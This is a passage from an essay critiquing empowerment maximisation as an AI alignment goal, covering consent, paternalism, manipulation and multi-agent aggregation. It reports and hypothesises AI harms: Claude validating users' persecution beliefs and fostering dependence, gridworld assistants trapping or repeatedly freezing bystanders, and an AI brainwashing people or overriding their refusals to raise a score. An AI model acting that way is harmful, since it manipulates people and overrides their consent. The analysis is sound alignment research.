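Consent is a person's free and informed agreement to what someone else does to them or for them. Paternalism is interference with a person against their will for their own good. Nearly everyone accepts some paternalism. A father who grabs his toddler at the kerb doesn't need her permission, even if he hurts her arm. Interfering with a competent adult needs a much stronger justification, and it isn't obvious that an AI would have one just because it knew more than the adult.

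### Power that someone refuses

The empowerment formula does not account for whether the agent agreed to be in its present state. Suppose Tom is a night watchman whose job gives him four possible outcomes, or 2 bits of empowerment. His firm offers to make him a manager, which would give him 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. He declines because he doesn't want authority over his friends. If an AI arranges the promotion anyway, Tom's empowerment rises to 4 bits, just as it would have if he had accepted.

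A defender of empowerment could correctly reply that being able to refuse is itself a kind of control, and the formula partly counts this. If the AI always respects Tom's answer, he can reach 20 outcomes before he gives it, four by refusing and 16 by accepting, which comes to 4.32 bits. If the AI will promote him whatever he says, he can reach only 16. But the extra empowerment he gets from being able to refuse disappears once he has answered.

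| | Bits before Tom answers | Bits afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI respects his answer and he accepts | 4.32 | 4 | 8.32 |
| AI respects his answer and he refuses | 4.32 | 2 | 6.32 |
| AI promotes him whatever he says | 4 | 4 | 8 |

An AI that adds up the two scores would respect Tom's answer if it expected him to accept and override it if it expected him to refuse, so he would have no effective right to say no.

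This problem also arises in medicine. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, considers a patient who refuses life-saving dialysis and doctors who ask a court to let them treat her by force. The essay argues that whether the doctors have a right to do this matters more than whether she is entitled to refuse, which puts the burden of justification on the people who want to interfere. An empowerment calculation includes no such burden, and it favours forced treatment whenever that would leave her able to do anything at all, because a dead patient has zero empowerment.

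One commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* thinks caring about empowerment leads naturally to an ethics of consent, and that a superintelligent AI should never act on people without their permission. It would notice what someone was trying to do and ask whether they wanted help. A consent rule would protect Tom from a forced promotion, but designers would have to add it separately, and an AI that maximised empowerment within the rule would still have a reason to talk Tom into saying yes.

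### Power that someone wants to give up

The most extreme test of the principle is a person's choice to die. JenniferRM, another reader of Cannell's essay, imagines someone living for 500 years with an empowering AI, climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn. The person then decides that they no longer consent to being in this world, and plans to end their life with a ceremony and some art. Nothing in the case suggests illness or a sudden crisis. Death would reduce the person's empowerment to zero, so the AI can't both respect the decision and maximise their empowerment.

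Cannell first replies that an AI devoted to this one person would never want them to give up. He adds that the AI's wishes might no longer matter if it had already made the person very powerful. The reply in the thread is that if people must overpower or negotiate with an AI to get something they may validly want, they are relying on their ability to correct it, so the goal itself has failed.

He also suggests that an AI serving all of humanity might accept some suicides, because they would barely lower total empowerment. But then the AI would be permitting the death for a reason unrelated to the person's decision, since a death the person didn't want would lower the total by the same amount.

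Cannell later gives four arguments for a stronger claim, that any fully successful alignment target would prevent suicide. He therefore thinks that preventing suicide counts in favour of empowerment. His standard for success is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

The first is about Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray gives him a benign brain tumour that makes him want to die. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to step in, and afterwards he would probably accept a treatment that removed his depression. Cannell believes that suffering causes suicidal thinking and that nearly everyone would choose to end the suffering without dying if they could. This is a good argument for offering treatment and for stopping someone in a crisis, because it rests on what the person would accept. It doesn't apply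 to someone who isn't suffering, has considered the alternatives for years and still declines them.

Cannell then considers all the possible versions of Bob. The suicidal ones prefer worlds without themselves and the others prefer worlds with themselves, so an AI could satisfy both by preventing suicidal thoughts from arising, which would result in more happy Bobs and fewer suicidal ones. But the AI would then be choosing which preferences will exist, and it could use the same method to remove any inconvenient wish.

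The third argument is that greater intelligence makes agents more patient, which brings their goals closer to empowerment. But patience only determines how much later years count, not whether they are good. If someone judges each future year to be 1 unit worse than not living it, greater patience would strengthen their reason to die, because the total value of those years falls from −10 at a discount factor of 0.9 to −100 at 0.99.

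Cannell argues that most people don't want to die and prefer that others don't either, so their preferences would prevail once everyone's were combined. But consent is supposed to protect people from being outvoted about their own lives. The majority may also be less united than he assumes. A commenter points out that euthanasia is legal in several countries, and considers it the right choice in some situations. A society can work hard to prevent suicide and still honour some requests to die, partly because the person asked. Euthanasia laws don't settle whether this is right, but they are evidence that not everyone wants to prevent every such death.

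Cannell accepts elsewhere that the goals of people who want to die don't converge on empowerment. He can hold both positions only if the ideal target doesn't depend on what those people want, but then empowerment is no longer a substitute for their values. Besides people who want to die, the AI would oppose a person who wanted to give a fortune to their children or resign from high office.

### Making someone want power

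Steiner objects that an empowering AI would prefer people to want nothing but power, because any other desire might lead them to use up their power. He expects the AI to want to persuade or alter people, as well as obstruct their choices.

Cannell calls this obviously incorrect. He argues that an AI maximising someone's long-term empowerment has no incentive to change their goals, because it doesn't care what those goals are. The formula supports him at any single moment, since Ruth can reach the same outcomes whether she loves travelling or hates it. But her desires affect what she does next. A patient AI counts her trip as a loss, so it would gain by making her lose interest in travel. Effective empowerment rewards this kind of change more directly. If someone has tea every morning, an AI could raise their score by making them pick one of four drinks at random.

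Another commenter compares two ways an AI could spend a Monday. It could gather resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, to use for the rest of their life. Or it could brainwash the person into wanting more power, so that from Tuesday onwards they gathered more resources themselves. The first is good and the second is bad, but the commenter can't see how the formula would distinguish them.

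The AI might even prefer brainwashing Ruth to giving her money. Suppose the gift gives her 16 possible outcomes, but she spends half the money and has eight outcomes left. If the AI brainwashes her instead, she starts with eight outcomes but saves everything she earns and soon has 32. From then on she has 5 bits of empowerment instead of 3, so an AI that gives enough weight to the future would brainwash her.

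Cannell replies that an AI more capable than humans could create wealth for Ruth more effectively than it could turn her into someone who creates it. That is plausible, but the AI could do both. Making her richer also wouldn't reduce its incentive to stop her from spending, because spending half her money lowers her empowerment by 1 bit whether she has £1,600 or £1.6 million.

Cannell's own essay also limits this reply. He describes using clever words to influence people towards greater empowerment as an easy early gain, and he expects the AI to want to change some aspects of people's minds once those minds start to limit people's power. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest because goals converge on empowerment, but his critics dispute that they do.

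His second defence is that the AI must preserve people's identity. To calculate someone's empowerment a century from now, it has to find that same person in the predicted future, so it gains nothing by replacing Ruth with a more powerful stranger.

Steiner answers that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and search for the most powerful being that still counted as Ruth. The result would depend on how the designers had defined her. The gridworld experiments identify an agent by its inputs and outputs, so a brainwashed Ruth with the same eyes and hands would still count as Ruth. If the definition also required her to keep her memories, the AI could still change what she cared about.

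A test that included Ruth's values would offer more protection, but people's values change naturally as they grow up, fall in love or read books. Designers would have to say which changes were acceptable, which would require knowing a good deal about human values. A numerical limit wouldn't be enough. If the AI could alter 1 per cent of Ruth's remaining original values each year, she would change little from one year to the next, but after a century she would have only about 37 per cent of her original values left.

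Cannell accepts part of the objection. He agrees that the AI might want to make people as patient as it is, turning them into their most long-term selves, but he considers this a small change compared with turning them into someone else. It would be a large change for Ruth. If she were patient enough and gave no separate weight to short-term pleasure, she would never take the trip, and the AI would have ended their disagreement by changing what she wants.

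### Counsel and manipulation

It is hard to write a ban on brainwashing without a clear way to distinguish it from good advice. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone has found a principled difference. He thinks people intuitively treat free will as a cause that has no earlier cause. On this view, a person is manipulated when their action originates in someone else's will. But every human desire has earlier causes, such as biology, upbringing and circumstances, and the better an AI understood them, the less meaningful it would find the distinction.

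Byrnes examines several replacements, including a stopgap from the researcher Max Harms that would penalise an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms accepts that this would discourage even harmless conversations about the history of philosophy. He explains in the comments that he means people's basic values and not their plans. The AI could tell someone a shop was closed, but it couldn't tell them harrowing stories about pigs to make them care more about pigs.

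Another possibility is an AI that provides information but has no preference about what people conclude from it. Byrnes objects that a good teacher cares whether students understand, and works out how to correct their mistakes. He wants AI to explain difficult truths about its own risks, and he doubts that an indifferent AI could do this well.

Consent could help distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation. One commenter on Byrnes's post notes that influence someone has agreed to may count as therapy or coaching. The reply is that a fair number of people consent to these and later feel manipulated by the therapist or coach. Approval afterwards is even weaker evidence, since successful brainwashing would leave its victim glad of it. Many people refuse to try heroin even though they expect that they would enjoy it and want more, judging the change before it can affect their judgement.

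Cannell responds to Byrnes that every alignment target faces this problem, as parents do with their children. He also concedes that manipulating people could sometimes be the best way to maximise their long-term potential. This concession is serious because other targets can at least penalise manipulation, even if nobody can define it perfectly. An AI that only maximises empowerment would manipulate people whenever that increased their empowerment.

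### Shaping the world and being shaped by it

A person who could never be influenced couldn't learn, so they wouldn't be safe or free in any useful sense. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure this openness as plasticity, which is how much an agent's observations can influence its actions. This is empowerment in reverse. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, and vice versa. An AI is part of a person's environment, so its power over the person is also the person's plasticity towards it.

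They also extend a conservation law from information theory. In its simplest form it is

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

Here A is the agent's whole sequence of actions and O is its whole sequence of observations. The first term on the right measures the influence of earlier actions on later observations, and the second measures the influence of earlier observations on later actions. Their sum is the total information that the two sequences share.

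Suppose a person and a machine exchange signals for ten rounds. In each round, the person presses one of two buttons and then sees one of two lights. The sequences of presses and lights can share at most 10 bits of information. The person's influence on the lights and the lights' influence on the person can't add up to more than that, so a large influence in one direction limits the other. If the person presses at random and each button always turns on a different light, the person's influence is 10 bits and the lights have none. If the lights are random and the person always presses the button that matches the last light, the lights' influence is 9 bits, because the first press comes before any light. That leaves at most 1 bit for the person's influence.

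Abel and colleagues conclude that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension, so anyone designing an agent has to consider both. More of one doesn't always mean less of the other, since an exchange that uses only part of its capacity leaves room for both to grow. But when they conflict, an AI that maximises a person's empowerment has no reason to preserve their ability to learn, unless learning will give them more control later. Maximising plasticity would be no better, because it doesn't distinguish between a student who learns from a teacher and a victim who gives in to a manipulator.

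### What people approve of

Some evidence about influence in ordinary use of AI comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper defines disempowerment differently from the formula, as the extent to which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. This measure doesn't directly count freedom or wealth, so even a prisoner can do well on it.

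The same event can be disempowering under one definition but not the other. In one of the researchers' examples, a person who values a forest but has little time asks an AI to draft a public comment about plans to clear it. If the comment misstates the person's position, they have been disempowered in the researchers' sense. Their empowerment in bits hasn't changed, because they could still have written their own comment.

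The researchers usually couldn't see what users did after a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for harm, using an automated tool that rates conversations without revealing them. The most common serious problem, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 (fewer than 1,500 in the sample). About one in 300 conversations showed signs of a severely vulnerable user. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

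In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that people were persecuting them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and advised them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users called it "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. A few later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

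Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment nevertheless received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. These conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kinds of users who gave feedback may have changed. The ratings suggest that an AI can't establish meaningful consent just by checking that people are pleased. They don't show that users liked conversations that harmed them, because the study measured potential harm and only some users leave ratings.

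But the researchers warn against treating every kind of dependence as a loss. The ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and deference can be a free choice. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars hasn't lost anything that matters under the researchers' definition. An AI that insisted on keeping all of a person's abilities in use would be paternalistic too.

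### Whether other targets are more paternalistic

Empowerment might still be the least paternalistic target. An AI could instead do what people say, what they mean, what they would want if they knew more, or what is good for them. Each of these gives it more room than the last to correct the person it serves. If a very powerful AI made the wrong correction, people might never be able to undo it. This is a form of value lock-in, in which a technology fixes a set of values so firmly that later generations can't change them. An AI that gave people more choices wouldn't have to decide which choice was best, and people could keep changing their minds.

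That is an advantage over an AI with a fixed picture of the good life. But maximising empowerment also locks in the value that more control is better. Tom and the person who has lived for 500 years both reject that value, and they couldn't persuade the AI to make an exception. Designers would also have to decide whether people may limit their own future choices. If someone wants to take on a crushing debt, stopping them is paternalistic, but letting them do it leaves them with fewer options later.

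One remedy for the encryption box was to measure what people can plan as well as what their actions could cause. If the AI judged this by what people believed they could do, it could raise their score by lying to them. For example, someone who wrongly thought a dead switch controlled the lights would seem to have gained an option. Repeated dealings would give the AI a reason to keep people's trust, but that only discourages lies they are likely to discover.

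The case against paternalism supports leaving people's options open and letting them decide which to use, keep or give up. It is a much stronger argument for limiting what an AI may take away without consent than for aiming to give people as much control as possible. Even that limit is hard to apply when one person's choice reduces what someone else can do, since the AI may not be able to get consent from everyone it affects.

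## Whether many agents can be empowered at once

Suppose Mina and Joe each have a switch for the same lamp, as on many staircases, and the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. If Joe leaves his switch down, Mina decides whether the lamp is on, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment over it. Joe likewise has 1 bit if Mina leaves her switch alone. But if Joe sets his switch by tossing a coin and Mina can't see the result before she acts, the lamp is on half the time whatever she does, so her empowerment over it is zero. If he puts his switch up only one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits, the same as with the faulty lamp that did the opposite one time in ten, because Joe's choices affect her exactly as that fault would.

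Mina and Joe each score 1 bit on the assumption that the other does nothing, but they can't both rely on that at once. The lamp has only two states, so together they can never determine more than 1 bit about it. If they take turns and can see the lamp, whoever moves last has the whole bit. "Everyone's empowerment" therefore has no definite value until we specify what the others are assumed to do when each person's score is calculated. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this assumption explicit by defining a person's empowerment relative to a particular policy for the robot that shares their world, so the same person in the same room can have a different score if the robot follows a different policy.

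One could instead assume that everyone seeks as much influence as possible. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats other agents' actions as interference and looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its own influence by changing only its own mix of actions. For the lamp, every such equilibrium leaves at least one person with no influence. If both had some influence, Joe could increase his by using both positions of his switch equally often, which would reduce Mina's to zero.

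### What two people can control between them

Engineers study the same problem when several senders share one receiver, an arrangement they call a multiple-access channel. Let A₁ and A₂ be the two people's actions, S′ the later state, and R₁ and R₂ the number of bits each person can determine at the same time. If the two choose independently, then for any given mixes of actions

R₁ ≤ I(A₁; S′ | A₂)

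R₂ ≤ I(A₂; S′ | A₁)

R₁ + R₂ ≤ I(A₁, A₂; S′)

The first line limits Mina to what her action reveals about the state when Joe's action is known, and the second does the same for Joe. The third limits their total to what the two actions together reveal about the state. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv used these bounds in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012) to study empowerment when two agents share an environment. The table applies the bounds to three simple devices, each with two switches.

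| Device | Most that either person can control | Most that both can control together |
|---|---|---|
| A separate lamp for each switch | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| A display showing how many switches are up | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| One lamp that is on when exactly one switch is up | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Neither person limits the other when they have separate lamps. When they share one lamp, every bit that one gains is a bit the other can't have, although they could take turns, each controlling it half the time. The display is in between, because a reading of 1 doesn't show whose switch is up.

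Coordination can increase the total. If Mina and Joe set their switches by independent coin tosses, the display shows 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. If they instead arrange for both switches to be on a third of the time, both off a third of the time and different the rest of the time, the three readings become equally likely and the total rises from 1.5 to 1.58 bits. In a numerical search of small channels, Capdepuy and colleagues never found coordination more than doubling the total. They also prove that the gain disappears when the information in the shared plan is subtracted, so coordination gives the pair more control over the display but doesn't increase the control they have independently of the plan.

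In one spatial example, two agents share a corridor. Each can step left, step right or stay still, but they can't occupy the same tile. With two empty tiles between them, they control 3.17 bits in total, or 1.58 bits each. When they stand side by side, the total falls to 2.5 bits because some combinations of moves have the same result.

If the agents can only step left or right, however, standing side by side doesn't lower their joint score. The four combinations of moves lead to four different arrangements, including one where they bump into each other and stay put, so the score is 2 bits, the same as if they were far apart. When the measured state includes everyone's position, getting in someone's way counts as influence over the world, so a high joint score doesn't mean that people are leaving one another alone. Capdepuy and colleagues study only a single step with two agents who can see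 everything, and they don't know whether their results extend to more complicated situations.

### Shared gains and dominance

Many improvements, such as good street lighting and clean water, help everyone. If Mina and Joe are locked in a hall and an AI opens the door to a large garden, each can now stay or go, so each gains 1 bit of empowerment and neither limits the other. A robot can also help several people by moving considerately. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof trained a robot to increase the empowerment of people around it while it travelled to its own destination. People reached their destinations sooner, the robot still moved efficiently, and participants in a user study considered it more social than robots using other leading methods.

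Whether agents can gain empowerment together may depend on their relative strength. Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. A separate agent controlled each pendulum and tried to maximise its influence over the pendulum's angle, which is greatest near the upright position. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung its pendulum upright and used the tendon to hold the other one down. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. If one agent worked for the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could get upright in many cases where it would otherwise have failed.

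In a second simulation, Shah and colleagues gave 125 birds a tendency to align with their neighbours, which gradually reduced each bird's control over its own direction. When every bird also tried to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams flying in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In another version, 99 birds worked to empower a single leader. They aligned with one another while the leader flew the opposite way. The leader's empowerment rose, but the others gave up their freedom to choose a direction. An AI that serves one person could impose a similar loss on people who never agreed to it.

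### A user's assistant and a bystander

Yang and colleagues study this risk with three agents: an assistant, the user it is trained to help, and a bystander. They measure how much the bystander loses as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. The comparison keeps the same world and the same rules of behaviour for the user and bystander, and changes only the assistant. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

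The theorem concerns actions that give the user more empowerment than the reference assistant would, now and later, and give the bystander less. Closing a doorway that the bystander needs is one such action if it also helps the user. An assistant disempowers the bystander if it chooses these actions often enough that the resulting losses exceed anything the bystander gains from the rest of its behaviour. For example, if an assistant makes three more of these choices than the reference (after discounting), and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, the bystander loses at least 1.5 bits and ends up worse off unless they gain at least that much in other ways. The proof mostly adds up gains and losses. It shows when the losses amount to disempowerment, but not how often assistants will cause them.

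Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and bystander each walked towards a goal, earned a point for reaching it and then received a new goal elsewhere. The researchers gave the assistant four sets of abilities, with 100 layouts for each, and trained it either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither version received a reward for helping or harming the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

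| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of training differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable. A more capable assistant wasn't always worse for the bystander. One trained on empowerment disempowered the bystander less often when it could move any box than when it had to walk up to one. Yang and colleagues suggest that moving any box gave it more ways to help the user, so it was less likely to need one that harmed the bystander.

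The researchers also watched what happened in some of the worst layouts, and found a different cause in each of the four conditions:

- An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.
- One that could also pull boxes used them to build a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. This didn't happen in every training run.
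- One that could move boxes from a distance left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there.
- One that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

Whether an assistant disempowers the trapped bystander depends on the reference used for comparison. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so compared with that, the bystander is worse off with an assistant that leaves the box alone. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander loses nothing, because the box was there from the start. The choice of reference therefore settles the moral question of whether failing to help someone counts as disempowering them, even if nobody discusses it.

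Yang and colleagues think an assistant trained on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The assistant trained on empowerment had less reason to do this because its estimate of the user's empowerment always assumed that the bystander would move at random. If that explanation is right, its low freezing rate of 27 per cent comes partly from that simplifying assumption. An assistant that took account of its own power to freeze people could have a strong incentive to use it. In the lamp example, jamming Joe's switch would raise Mina's empowerment from zero to 1 bit.

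The estimate was crude. It tried each of a person's possible first moves, let everyone move at random for two more steps, and recorded where that person ended up. A bystander who merely settled into a routine therefore wouldn't seem to have lost empowerment. But the estimate missed influence that takes longer than three steps, and it ignored how a bystander might respond. In the experiments the bystander kept walking towards each new goal, while a real person might complain, negotiate or unplug the assistant. The program that generated the layouts also looked for places where boxes could trap the user, which gave the assistant something to do. The rates are good evidence that helping one person can easily disempower another, but they don't show how often this would happen in a home or office.

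### Counting the bystander too

One possible remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test with 110 new layouts, in which agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Training on the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

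The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant may fit society's values better, although this depends on whose interests it should serve. Someone paying for an assistant might prefer the version that ignored the bystander. The test gave both people equal weight, and the researchers know of no objective way to choose the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them could do.

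Yang and colleagues attribute the sum to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. But that paper defines "joint empowerment" differently, as the channel capacity from all the agents' combined actions to the next state, treating the group as a single agent. The researchers wanted teams of simulated agents to react to one another instead of relying on fixed expectations, so they added joint empowerment to the ordinary reward for a shared task. They point out that empowerment doesn't measure whether a reaction is good, and they rely on the task reward for that, which an AI whose only goal was empowerment wouldn't have.

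### Sum, minimum or single agent

An aggregate turns many agents' scores into one number for the AI to increase. Besides the sum and the joint score, a designer could use the minimum, which is the empowerment of whoever has least. Suppose an AI can arrange lamps for Mina and Joe in three ways. They could have three each, Mina could have seven and Joe none, or they could share four that each work like the one on the staircase. The last arrangement appears twice in the table because its individual scores depend on what each person assumes about the other.

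| Arrangement | Mina | Joe | Sum | Minimum | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lamps each | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Seven for Mina, none for Joe | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Four shared, assuming the other's switches stay still | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Four shared, assuming the other tosses coins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Most people would probably choose to give Mina and Joe three lamps each. If each person's score assumes that the other's switches stay still, none of the aggregates is highest for that split. The sum and the minimum are both highest when they share the lamps and each can undo everything the other does, and the joint score is highest when Mina has all the lamps.

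The channel bounds correct the double counting. When Mina and Joe share four lamps, they have only 4 bits to divide between them, so the corrected sum is 4 and the highest possible minimum is 2. After this correction, the minimum is highest with three lamps each, but the sum is highest when Mina gets all seven. The sum does favour equality when people divide a fixed number of outcomes, because empowerment is logarithmic. Sixteen outcomes split evenly give a sum of 6 bits, while fifteen for one person and one for the other give only 3.9. But independent choices multiply the number of outcomes, so each new lamp adds 1 bit for Mina however many she already has. An AI maximising the sum would therefore take Joe's only lamp if it could turn the parts into two lamps for her.

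The minimum protects Joe here, but it fails when someone has no empowerment and doesn't want any. The traveller who settled on an island for good has a score of zero, the lowest possible. While the traveller stays there, the minimum is zero whatever happens to everyone else, so an AI maximising it could take away everyone else's choices without lowering the score. It could raise the minimum only by making the traveller leave. A designer could break ties by comparing the second-lowest score, then the third, and so on. That would give the AI a reason to preserve other people's choices, but making the traveller leave would still improve the result.

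The joint score has the opposite fault, since it ignores who has control. Seven switches give the group 7 bits whether seven people have one each or one person has them all, so a dictatorship can score as well as a free society. It can even score better, because one person working all the switches doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. The joint score also gives the staircase lamp 1 bit when Mina wants it on and Joe wants it off, although at most one of them can get their way.

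Cannell is more optimistic about groups. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* treats companies and other organisations as agents, and argues that two agents with the same goals would coordinate almost automatically because acting as one gives both a higher score. This is plausible for two AI systems with identical goals and a shared model of the world, which is the case Cannell describes. But people rarely have identical goals, and a member of a powerful organisation may have little say in what it does.

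All three aggregates also depend on who belongs to the group, which is harder to decide if AI systems count. A designer could first state how a fair aggregate should behave and then derive the formula from those requirements, as Heitzig and Potham do for their human power metric.

### When control conflicts with what everyone wants

Suppose a designer found a fair way to divide control, so that each person decided their own affairs and nobody interfered. People could still end up with an outcome that all of them liked less than another one. Sen proved in 1970 that no rule for ranking outcomes can satisfy three modest conditions at once:

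1. The rule works whatever preferences people have.
2. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
3. At least two people each have some personal matter on which their own preference settles the ranking.

His example involves a prude, a libertine and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine's first choice is for the prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

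Each man should decide whether he himself reads a book. The prude would rather not read it, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it". The libertine would rather read it than not, so "the libertine reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men would rather the prude read it than the libertine, so the second condition ranks "the prude reads it" above "the libertine reads it". The ranking is now circular, which makes it incoherent in the sense used at the start.

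An AI that adds up bits of empowerment won't produce this circle, because it gives every future a single number that doesn't depend on what the two men prefer. If it protects each man's choice about his own reading, the libertine will read the book, although both men would rather the prude read it. Making the prude read it would give both men an outcome they prefer, but would take the choice away from both of them.

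The men could instead make a deal in which the prude agrees to read the book and the libertine agrees not to. Both would gain, and both would have agreed voluntarily. But once the libertine has kept his side, the prude would rather leave the book unread, so the deal may need to bind him, which would remove one of his options. An AI maximising the men's empowerment would count that as a loss and have a reason to help him break his promise.

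## Which agents count when AI systems are included

Mina and Joe are plainly agents, but an AI that tried to empower "all agents" would also have to decide whether to count the timer on the landing light, the company that made the lamp, the family cat and itself. The empowerment formula can't settle this because, as Cannell admits, it gives a score to anything with an output. If someone rolls a die and each face turns on a different lamp, the channel from the die to the lamps has a capacity of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, although nothing chooses how the die lands. An AI that maximised the total over all output channels could therefore raise it by making huge numbers of dice and lamps.

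### A test for agency

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points to a definition of an agent that would exclude the dice. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. It ends up where it meant to go three times in four, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

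0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten. A mouse that has enough trials to notice will start going left. It would also switch sides if the ice changed so that it usually slipped the wrong way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe has an effect too, but it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

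Empowerment doesn't measure this difference. The mouse has 0.19 bits of empowerment over its position, and so does a clockwork mouse whose wheels can turn either way but which always goes right.

The table applies the test to four systems.

| System | What changes | Does the system adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | The cheese is usually on the other side | Yes, once it has learned this |
| Company | Customers care more about price | Yes, it sets a different price |
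| Thermostat | The heater starts to cool the room | No |
| Program with a fixed policy | Its controls have different effects | Usually not, unless someone retrains it |

Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. They also count a program's training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program. This definition may explain well where goal-directed behaviour comes from, but it is awkward to use for deciding whom an AI should empower. The designer would count once as a person and again as part of the thermostat's creation, and a company with 500 employees would count as an agent in addition to those employees.

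Language models are a harder case than the fixed program in the table. A model's weights may stay the same after training, but if someone tells it that two buttons have swapped functions, it can often infer that it should press the other one, so it may pass the test within a conversation.

The number of agents also depends on how finely one describes a system. Some learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how good each action would be. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they model the parts separately and one when they model the whole program. Cannell similarly observes that the two halves of a human brain normally coordinate so well that they form one agent, but patients whose halves have lost their connection can behave as if they were two. Because the same brain could count once or twice, anyone adding up scores has to choose a level of description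 first.

### How wide to draw the circle

Under the heading "Empower whom or what?", Cannell asks whether an empowering AI would serve all of humanity, aliens, animals, the earth, dead people or fictional beings. He answers that it might, depending on how broadly it recognises agents. He thinks broader conceptions of agency are probably more robust in the long term, and notes that some people already extend their concern to animals, plants and the wishes of the dead.

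Cannell gives one good reason to avoid a narrow list. An AI that served only certain named people might try to end reproduction, presumably because children would use resources without adding to the score. A definition based on human biology could also exclude people who had moved their minds onto computers, as he hopes they will.

But he also suggests defining agents as systems whose outputs have a high-capacity channel to the future, so what counts as an agent would depend on the quantity the AI is maximising. A prisoner in a locked cell has few options and might barely qualify. If the AI were trying to raise the empowerment of the least empowered agent, it could succeed by confining that person until they no longer counted as an agent. Byrnes describes a similar danger in the comments on the essay. Someone who is upset by another person's helplessness can help them, avoid thinking about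 them, or stop seeing them as someone who matters. He doesn't know how to train an AI to reliably choose to help.

Byrnes also asks how someone would spend $1 trillion to empower their pet turtle as much as possible, and says he has no idea. He uses the example to question whether an AI would learn a robust concept of empowerment. Its training would mostly contain everyday cases of people empowering people, which don't show how to extend the concept to unfamiliar cases. He would prefer researchers to work out the formula themselves, give it its own name and train the AI on many worked examples.

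The formula gives a strange result for the turtle. If the turtle can step in four directions, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences of 20 steps. A machine that tracked its steps and produced a different result for each sequence would give it 40 bits of empowerment, four times as many as a person choosing among 1,000 outcomes has. The turtle would not know that it was controlling anything. If the AI instead counted only results that the turtle could plan for, the AI would soon run out of useful ways to spend the money. To empower every kind of agent, an AI therefore has to know what each kind can understand.

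### Why a fixed budget flows to copies

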